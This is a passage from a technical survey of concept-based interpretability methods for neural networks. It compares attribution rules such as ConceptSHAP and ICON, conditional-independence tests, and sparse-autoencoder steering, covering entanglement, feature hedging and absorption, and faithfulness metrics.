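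*The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) defends such shares by arguing that they are compatible with any causal structure among the variables. Suppose a score depends only on fire, but people light candles because it is dark. Darkness then contributes to high scores through the candles, even though its coefficient in a regression is zero. This is a good defence if the question is what produces high scores in the world. But an auditor usually wants to know what the network responds to in a picture, and darkening a picture without adding a flame would not change this score.

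*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) introduced a rule that gives no credit to an unused variable. With two variables, it divides the total in proportion to their unique shares. In the table, the unique shares for the first network are 0.64 and 0, so darkness gets all the credit. For the second network they are 0.2 and 0.2, so each concept gets half. The rule is therefore right for both networks, and it reduces the share of $x_3$ in Cho and Joseph's example to 0.0000005.

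The rule becomes fragile as the correlation approaches 1. At 0.999, the unique shares for the first network are 0.002 and 0, so the division depends on a difference of 0.2% of the variance, which noise could easily hide. If the two concepts always occur in equal amounts, both unique shares are zero and the rule gives each concept half. Cho and Joseph make the rule more practical for noisy data by first selecting the variables that improve prediction and giving the rest zero. But selection can't help when the variables are identical, and *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls estimating the importance of one of them "an impossible inferential task".

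Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it creates other forms of bias. The unique share is based on leaving out one variable at a time, and they recommend a slightly modified version of that method.

### Shapley shares for concepts

Yeh and colleagues apply the Shapley rule to concepts in a method called ConceptSHAP. In place of $R^2$, they use their completeness score $\eta$, the share of above-chance accuracy that the concept amounts preserve. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the share of concept $c_i$ is

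$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\bigl[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is how much the concept adds to a set $S$ of other concepts, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that set comes before it. This is the only rule that meets these four conditions. The shares add up to the total completeness, two concepts that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero. Finally, if an analyst combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

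The third condition applies only to a concept that adds nothing to any set, including the empty one, so a concept the network doesn't use can still receive credit. Suppose a network is always right and answers "jack-o'-lantern" exactly when a picture is dark, which is half the time. If fire is present in 80% of the dark pictures and 20% of the others, fire alone predicts the answer with 80% accuracy, and its completeness is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$. Fire adds 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it follows darkness, so its ConceptSHAP share is the average, 0.3.

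Shapley shares also depend on which other concepts are on the list. If the list contains two copies of a concept, they split its credit and each looks less important. For a set of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues avoided the clearest cases by removing near-duplicate concept vectors, which reduced 70 concepts to 53. They tested how well their method finds concepts using generated pictures of up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels. Participants in a user study identified all five from example images, but each shape appeared independently of the others, so this test provides little evidence about correlated concepts.

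In their text example, they compare concepts' shares of the credit with the effect of changing the input. They found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They then added five short passages typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before this change, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

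| Typical content | ConceptSHAP share | Average prediction after adding passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder negative wording ("not", "too") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Comments on plot and characters | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Praise ("excellent", "wonderful") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism moved the prediction almost three times as far as the milder wording, yet it has a smaller share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps identify weakly negative reviews that are otherwise hard to classify. That would raise its contribution to accuracy without making the network respond more strongly to it. The published shares add up to 0.90, but the first condition requires a total of 0.97.

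### Testing whether a concept adds anything

An auditor may not need to divide the credit if a test can show that one of the concepts adds nothing. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) defines three testable kinds of importance. A concept is marginally important if the model's output depends on it statistically, and conditionally important if the output still depends on it once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be marginally important for the class "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. A concept is locally important for a single picture if fixing its observed amount changes the distribution of outputs, given the observed amounts of some other concepts.

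The tests work like a betting game. To test whether fire is conditionally important, the analyst takes an image and replaces its amount of fire with a random value typical of images with the same other concepts. A bettor then wagers that the real amount fits the model's output better than the replacement does. The bettor's wealth starts at 1 and changes in each round according to

$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t),$$

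where $v_t$ is the fraction staked and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If fire adds nothing, the real and replaced amounts are interchangeable and the bettor wins nothing on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the analyst can stop at 20 and call fire important. Concepts that reach the threshold sooner rank higher.

Teneggi and Sulam tried this on generated pictures of coloured handwritten digits. They trained a network to count each kind of digit, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and tested which of its other counts were important for its count of red threes. In the generator, the number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, which influenced the number of red threes together with the orange threes. The number of blue zeros therefore adds no information about red threes once the number of green fives is known. With a suitable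 measure of fit, the conditional test kept false alarms for blue zeros within the 5% limit. A version that could detect only linear patterns almost never identified any digit as important. With 100 samples, the ranking was unreliable and put blue twos, which are unrelated to red threes, ahead of green fives.

The local test found green fives important for the red-three count whenever a picture contained orange threes. The statistical dependence is real, but it is probably weak evidence of how the network works. A network can count red threes by looking at them, and a heat map highlighted only those digits. Teneggi and Sulam consider the heat map misleading because it does not show the dependence on green fives. But that dependence could come entirely from how they generated the pictures. The list of concepts did not include the actual number of red threes, and conditioning on that number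 would probably have removed the link. A conditional test can therefore credit the wrong concept when the one the network uses is missing from the list.

The opposite error happens when two concepts in the list carry the same information. Neither adds anything once the other is known, so a conditional test finds neither important even if the network depends on what they share. Teneggi and Sulam also tested eight vision-language models on animal photographs, with 20 attributes per species, half of them absent from that species. They compared each method's ten highest-ranked attributes with the human annotations, using an F1 score that equals 1 for a perfect match. The marginal test scored 0.65 and the conditional test 0.57. That comparison can't show which test describes the models better, because a model doesn't have to use every attribute an animal has.

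These tests need a good estimate of how each concept varies given the others. Teneggi and Sulam estimated this from data for about 20 concepts, and note that doing so may be hard in other settings. If the estimate is wrong, the replaced amounts look unnatural and the bettor may win even though the concept adds nothing.

### ICON

Rane and colleagues combine several of these ideas in ICON ("Independent Canonical Concepts"). It measures how much of the variance in a layer's embeddings each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome, such as whether an image shows melanoma. ICON uses labels for the audit images rather than concept amounts read from CAVs, which may be mixed.

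Its first step is partial least squares, a method for relating two large sets of correlated variables. Let $H$ hold the embeddings, with one row per image, and let $C$ hold the labels for the concepts and the outcome, all rescaled to variance 1. The method looks for a weighted combination of neurons and a weighted combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible:

$$\max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\,Cv)\quad\text{with } \lVert u\rVert=\lVert v\rVert=1 .$$

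It then subtracts what this pair of combinations accounts for and looks for another pair in the remainder. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance. A layer may have thousands of neurons while the audit set may have only a few hundred images, so a few combinations are easier to estimate reliably than a separate effect for every concept on every neuron.

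If darkness and fire usually occur together, the same combination may contain both, and its variance still has to be divided. ICON does this sequentially. Within each combination, it orders the concepts by their squared weights and gives each one the extra variance it explains after those ahead of it. The strongest contributor therefore gets everything it shares with weaker ones. If $\Delta_{ik}$ is the extra variance of concept $k$ in neuron combination $i$, and $\gamma_i$ describes how that combination is spread across the neurons, the concept's importance is

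$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)=\sum_i\frac{\lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2\,\Delta_{ik}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)} .$$

ICON reports an unexplained share for the variance that neither the concepts nor the outcome explains, and all the shares in a layer add up to 1. A large unexplained share may mean that the concept list is incomplete or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish between these two causes.

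### Tests on generated images and skin cancer

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small generated images made of simple shapes. Of 100 candidate concepts, only 15 influenced the images. Another 60 were correlated with one of those 15, at strengths between 0.2 and 0.6. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept in the generator would produce. They trained 90 networks and audited each with 500 images and 30 randomly chosen concepts. The error below is half the sum of the differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

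| Layer | ICON | Best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal share) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique share) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique share) |

The other methods tested included Shapley shares, linear probes and two kinds of CAV. ICON's advantage came mainly from giving less credit to concepts that only correlated with a relevant one. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe gave to irrelevant concepts grew at least eightfold, while the importance that ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth. In the layer before the output, ICON also needed only about 250 images to reach the accuracy that unique shares reached with about 5,000. At the output there is only one number to explain, so ordinary regression works well and ICON has no advantage.

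The simulation suits ICON's rule because the concepts that influenced the images varied independently. A relevant concept therefore overlapped only with irrelevant candidates, so giving the overlap to the stronger concept was usually right. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a network uses two correlated concepts, as in the second column of the first table.

To control which shortcuts skin-cancer classifiers could learn, the researchers inserted a microscope lens into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the dataset. As the shortcut got stronger, the accuracy that depended on it rose to 7.0 percentage points, and the lens's share of the explained variance at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. In the hidden layers, about 80% or more of the variance was unexplained.

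In the test where a linear probe assigned up to 12% of the importance to a lens that was absent from the network's training images, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, however often it occurred with melanoma in the audit images. The researchers also tested a network that had learned the lens shortcut. They added a timestamp, which was absent from this network's training images, to images with a lens so that the two were correlated. ICON again assigned the timestamp less than 1%, while the share assigned by a classifier-based CAV varied between 0.5% and 11% as the correlation changed.

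Comparing layers helped separate what a network encodes from what reaches its output. Both the clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images encoded the lens in their early layers. The clean network filtered it out a few layers before the output, but the other kept it.

### Binge drinking and brain age

Nobody knows the true importances for brain scans, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results by other means. In the network that identifies binge drinkers, ICON attributed about 40% of the variance at the output to sex, more than to any other concept. Once sex was accounted for, the outcome explained almost nothing more. In a second type of network, trained from scratch, sex accounted for 46%. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to body mass index, past addiction and the outcome as well.

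Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% after retraining on sex-balanced data, which supports ICON here. The original and balanced samples each contained about 6,000 people of similar ages, so a smaller sample did not cause the drop. In the original sample, sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23. If both sexes and both groups are about equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right $(1+0.23)/2=61.5\%$ of the time, slightly more often than the network was. The 53.3% accuracy after balancing suggests at most a weak signal beyond sex.

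The second network estimates a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers use the gap between estimated and actual age as a possible sign of disease, so it matters whether the estimate relies on scanner settings or social background. ICON attributed 77% of the output variance to age and left 22% unexplained. Leaving age aside, the researchers took the five concepts each method ranked highest, eight distinct concepts in all, and checked them in two ways.

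In one check, they selected people so that a concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error on this group with its error on a matched group that kept the correlation. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should be higher on the group without the correlation. In the other check, they tested whether the network's estimate still depended on the concept given age and the remaining seven concepts.

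| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Dependence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
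| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | Not testable | No |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant, which is evidence against the probe-based conclusion that the network relies on sex or income. Employment status, the probe's top concept, could not be checked this way because some age groups contained no retired people. The three concepts with a detected dependence were also ICON's top three after age. This match is less exact than it looks because four of ICON's shares round to 0.001 and blood pressure narrowly missed the significance threshold (0.0065 against 0.00625). Some agreement is also expected because the second check holds age constant, much as ICON does.

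### When the strongest contributor is the wrong one

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that variance shared by several concepts cannot be uniquely assigned to one of them. They call their rule a convention, chosen to reduce false alarms when auditors screen many concepts. The convention fails when an unused concept correlates with several used ones.

Suppose a network's score is the sum of two independent concepts, darkness and fire, each with variance 1. A third concept, "taken at Halloween", has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The network doesn't use the date, but Halloween alone explains 72% of the score's variance, while darkness and fire alone explain 50% each. A rule that credits the strongest concept first therefore gives Halloween 0.72. Whichever concept comes next gets 0.06, and the last gets 0.22. Because darkness and fire are tied, a small amount of noise in the audit data would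 determine which one appears almost four times as important as the other.

The outcome is a concept of this kind, because it correlates with every feature that helps to predict it. At the output of the brain-age network, age comes first and gets the square of its correlation with the estimate. Any accurate network would have a high value, whichever features of the scan it used. The network's estimates accounted for 75% of the variance in age, so ICON's 77% mostly reflects the network's accuracy. The change in error is better evidence that the network doesn't rely on a shortcut.

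This also limits the skin-cancer result. Rane and colleagues measured learned shortcuts only on audit images in which the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.30, so there was little overlap to divide. At a correlation of 0.94, ICON might give melanoma most of the credit for a shortcut that the network had learned. An auditor can reduce the problem by collecting images in which the suspected shortcut and the outcome are unrelated. For scores that add up the effects of uncorrelated concepts, all four rules give the same shares.

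### Variance in a layer is not use

A concept can explain much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. In the simulation, 13 of the 15 concepts that influenced the images were unrelated to the outcome. Two layers before the output, these 13 concepts accounted for 72 to 84% of the true importance, depending on the scenario, but only 1 to 2% at the output. A method that recovered the earlier layer's shares perfectly would mostly describe image content that the network later discards.

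A concept can also be essential to a network's output and explain very little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent features of its input, one easy to compute and the other hard. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The network computes both answers directly from this layer, so the tenfold difference does not reflect a difference in how much the answers depend on each feature.

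Part of the difference comes from the order of learning, since networks tend to learn easy features first and represent them more strongly. The difference shrank when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also encode a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, which can spread the hard feature's variance over many dimensions. ICON first gives every neuron the same variance, but this would probably not remove the bias, because most of the neurons responded to the easy feature.

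Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that training them to reconstruct a layer favours high-variance features, so the autoencoders may neglect other features that matter to the computation.

At the output, a concept's share is a share of the variance in the score itself, so it is closer to a measure of how much the model uses the concept. It still doesn't show how the score would respond if someone changed one concept and left the rest alone, because it only describes how the score varied across the audit images. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through several layers and using targeted tests to confirm the ones that ICON highlights.

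## Does changing one concept leave the others alone?

Shares of variance describe how a network's activations and output varied across a set of images. In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations directly and measures the effect. This is a stricter test of whether two concepts are separate, because a researcher can read one concept perfectly from a direction and still change another by moving an embedding along it. For example, in the two-neuron network, the vector (1, −1) gives a reading of fire without error, but a step along it also lowers darkness.

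The intervention reveals this only if the researcher also measures darkness. In language models, the usual intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations or sets a feature to a chosen value. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers can find a strong effect on the target without measuring whether steering also changes other concepts. It also describes a better design from work on clinical concepts. The researchers trained probes for the target and other concepts on unmodified embeddings, then kept the probes fixed while they varied the steering strength. This distinguishes concepts that steering can change selectively from concepts that the model encodes but entangles with others.

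### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention may also put a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the embeddings of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, with one embedding at $(r,0)$ and another at $(0,r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first embedding with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including one based on sparse autoencoders, moved representations away from those that real inputs produce.

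Some departures are harmless, because the later layers ignore the directions in which the embedding has moved. Others activate pathways that are silent on real inputs. For example, suppose a network's jack-o'-lantern score is

$$2\times\text{darkness}+\max(0,\ \text{fire}-3),$$

and the amount of fire in real pictures never exceeds 1. Steering fire to 5 raises the score by 2. The experiment seems to confirm that fire matters, although fire has never affected the score of a real picture. It does show that a strong enough push along the fire direction raises the score, so whether the result misleads depends on the claim it is meant to support. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps the changed activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate, though they regard it as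 only an initial step.

### What correlated concepts do to sparse autoencoders

Much steering work uses features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of directions learned from labelled examples. An SAE turns an embedding $a$ into a list of features $f$, usually much longer than the embedding, and rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

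The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$, usually with a penalty on active features. The idea is that a network can store more concepts than its embedding has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If each input involves only a few concepts, sparsity should help separate them. Confusingly, an SAE's encoder contains what earlier sections called decoding directions, and its decoder contains the encoding directions.

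Changing one concept can change others when the concepts are correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with too few features merges concepts that occur together. Suppose that 30% of pictures are dark without fire, 10% are dark with fire, and the rest have neither. The two concepts add perpendicular vectors of length one, and the SAE has a single feature that uses the same vector to read and to rebuild. If that vector is pure darkness, the SAE misses the fire in 10% of the pictures, and its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the vector 17° towards fire adds a small error to dark pictures without fire but lowers the average error to 0.07. The best single feature points in the direction of darkness plus 0.3 × fire. Chanin and colleagues used the same probabilities in one example and also found that a mixture gave the lowest error.

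In experiments with small trained SAEs, a single feature learned one of two concepts correctly when the concepts were independent. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature also contained a negative amount of the other concept. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for some positive correlations. When the SAE had a feature for each concept, it separated correlated concepts correctly unless one never occurred without the other.

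Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old features moved along the new directions, compared with random directions. An old feature that had contained part of a new one should lose that part. In one SAE, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took the most from an older feature for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

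Making the SAE wider makes a different fault more likely, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It affects a general concept that is always present when a more specific one is. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two active features, "short" and "starts with S". Instead, the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaves the general feature off, so that only one feature is active.

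In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words that start with S but was inactive on "short", while a feature for the word "short" was active. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for the letter S, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

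An explanation built on this SAE would give "starts with S" no credit for the model's answer, because the feature's activation is zero, which makes its contribution zero. All the credit would go to a feature labelled "short". Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

Hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs and absorption in wider and sparser ones, so no single size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small subsets of the features to rebuild the embedding on their own, but each subset then acts as a narrow SAE and hedges. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the small subsets less weight so that the two errors partly cancel. This improved most but not all measures on Gemma-2-2B.

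### Steering one of four concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that look separate also behave separately. They used an artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere from 0 to 1 by repeating some combinations more often. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested the probes and SAEs on sentences without the correlation.

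Correlational measures suggested that the concepts were well separated. Labelled probes gave the best readings until the correlation reached about 0.9, though these began to degrade above 0.5. Readings from sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences, did not degrade even at a correlation of 1. On the DCI metric, most SAE features helped predict only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe needed about ten of them before its readings stopped improving much.

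Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might fail to change its concept, but not that it would change others. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when they steered the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

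$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|},$$

where the sums cover only the values of other concepts. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own concept value with its effects on unrelated ones. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature with the effects that features for unrelated concepts have on that value.

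The sums leave out the target, so the scores have no upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means the target changed as much as all the unrelated values together. A feature for positive sentiment has eight unrelated values (two voices, two tenses and four domains), so if it changed each of them as much as its target, it would score 0.125. The scores slightly understate selectivity, because a shift from present to past tense changes both tense values and is counted twice. The table shows the average scores, with the best single score in brackets.

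| SAE type | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
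| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

ReLU SAEs are the simplest kind, and Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Steering usually changed the target in the intended direction, but a feature with a selectivity of 0.29 changes the unrelated values by a total of 3.4 times as much as its target. With eight unrelated values, each changes by an average of 43% as much as the target. No average selectivity in the table reaches 1, although a few individual features do.

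Correlated training data was not the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered six of the twelve averages and raised the other six. A complete correlation did seem to matter in the generated examples. When the SAE's training data had no such correlation, steering Gemma towards science produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the story was about "a brave little girl who was born with a heart condition". One story isn't enough to establish the effect, but a science feature that also carries positive sentiment would be expected to add words like "brave".

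The study covers only four concepts, in formulaic sentences, and both models are tiny by current standards. The steering was also strong enough to push the activations well outside their normal range, so some of the side effects might not occur in ordinary use.

The measurements also depend on probes, which may respond to more than one concept. Mueller and colleagues trained the probes on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and confirmed that each was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for the others. This is good evidence that the probes separate the concepts in ordinary sentences, but a probe can cancel out the usual variation in another concept without cancelling the unusual changes that steering causes. Some apparent changes in tense, for example, may therefore reflect an error in the tense probe rather than a change in what the model would write.

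### Additive effects can still be mixed

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The match was almost perfect, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, even at high correlations. This shows that the features don't interact, but it doesn't prove that they are separate.

Suppose steering the "fire" feature raises fire by 2 and darkness by 1, and steering the "darkness" feature raises darkness by 2 and fire by 1. If steering both raises each concept by 3, the effects are additive, even though each feature changes both concepts. Effects are also additive in any other linear mixture, including those in which a concept gets credit for something the network ignores.

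This can mislead a user who assumes that a feature's label names the cause of its effect. If the network's jack-o'-lantern score is 2 × darkness, steering the "fire" feature in this example raises the score by 2. Steering does cause the increase, but through darkness, much as a trace of darkness gave the "fire" CAV a perfect TCAV score. Repeating the experiment or steering harder would only make the user more confident that the network responds to fire.

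Additivity makes the mixing easier to correct once someone has measured it. If the effects also scale with the strength of the steering and reverse with its sign, the analyst could steer "fire" by two units and "darkness" by minus one. Fire would then rise by $2\times2-1=3$, and darkness would change by $2\times1-2=0$. The tests with pairs of features did not include negative steering, so it is unclear whether this works in practice.

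Side effects are not confined to artificial sentences. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 SAE features in each of four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, on text from Wikipedia. If steering adds $\alpha d$ to the activations $h$, a later feature $u_j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta u_j\approx\alpha\,\nabla_h u_j\cdot d .$$

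A feature therefore disturbs many others if its direction $d$ overlaps with many of these gradients. Statistics that Duan computed before steering, such as how crowded the directions around a feature are, partly predicted the side effects, though the best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only difference was that they disturbed fewer features, and in Pythia-70M, the only reliable difference was that their effects were more consistent. Duan measured changes in other SAE features, which may not correspond to concepts that a person would name.

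### Features that detect and features that control

A label can also fail because people usually choose it by looking at what activates a feature, which may differ from the feature's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 words or word pieces it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a word on the list.

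Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. One early feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". A later feature had an input score of 0, yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

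The separation partly follows from the definitions. A language model predicts the next word, so a feature that promotes "hair" may well be active on the words before it. Its input score would then be zero even if it had a clear and relevant trigger. Still, the words that activate a feature are a poor guide to what it will make the model write. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that choosing features only by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

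On a standard steering test with Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score gave a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE results that the test's creators had published, but much of this comes from a difference between the two set-ups. In their own runs, filtering the features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both.

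The steering test checks whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, but not whether unrelated concepts changed. A feature can therefore control its concept well and still be entangled. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen for their effect on the output, the steering effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. So the side effects in the original experiment did not come from choosing features that detect concepts instead of features that control them.

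### Faithfulness scores that a bad explanation can pass

Researchers who propose an explanation method usually test whether its explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model computes its output. A common test is to delete the most important concepts and measure how much the model's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that such tests are unreliable, because it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others and because the deletion may produce something unlike any real input.

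Both problems appear in a simple case. Suppose the score is 2 × darkness, and the "fire" direction is the true fire direction plus half the true darkness direction. The true directions are perpendicular and have length one. A dark picture with a flame has darkness 1 and fire 1. Deleting everything along the "fire" direction leaves darkness 0.4 and fire −0.2, so the score falls from 2 to 0.8. Fire appears important only because the deletion removed 60% of the darkness. The deletion also leaves a negative amount of fire, which no picture has.

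Other tests try to reproduce the model's output from the explanation using a second model, called a surrogate. ConceptSHAP's surrogate is a small trained network that rebuilds the embedding from the concept amounts. ICE, another method for discovering concepts, also rebuilds the embedding before running the model's last layer. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a user can't do such calculations mentally, and that neither surrogate uses the importance numbers that the user sees. Their alternative, SURF, uses only what the explanation contains. For class $i$, with importance $\alpha_{ik}$ and amount $p_{ik}$ for concept $k$, the reproduced score is

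$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,p_{ik}.$$

SURF then compares the surrogate's scores and probabilities for all classes with the model's own. Kumar and Ahuja checked the three tests on a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the model's last layer, and on versions in which random numbers replaced either the importances or everything. The table shows the share of probability that each surrogate assigned to the wrong classes.

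| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

With ICE's surrogate, the explanation with random importances got a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best with the completely random explanation, but it also failed on the perfect explanation, so part of the problem may be poor training. Agreement on the top class was misleading even with SURF's surrogate, which matched the model's top class on 97.5% of the images when the importances were random.

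Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class. SAEs did best but misplaced 19.5% of the probability. CRAFT, a widely used method, picked the model's top class 90.6% of the time but misplaced 87.8% of the probability. In a 2025 version of the paper, the researchers report that SAEs also had the smallest errors in two other image classifiers, but misplaced 57% of the probability in one and 23% in the other.

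A method can score poorly on SURF even if it found the right concepts. ICE, for example, uses TCAV scores as its importances. These are shares of images, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to a class score. A poor score does show that a user can't recover the model's output by adding up the displayed numbers. SURF covers only a network's last layer, where such a sum can be exact.

A perfect SURF score doesn't rule out entanglement either, because an invertible mixture of the true concepts still adds up to the exact class score. Steering can reveal the entanglement, but only if the researcher has a measure of darkness that is not itself mixed with fire.
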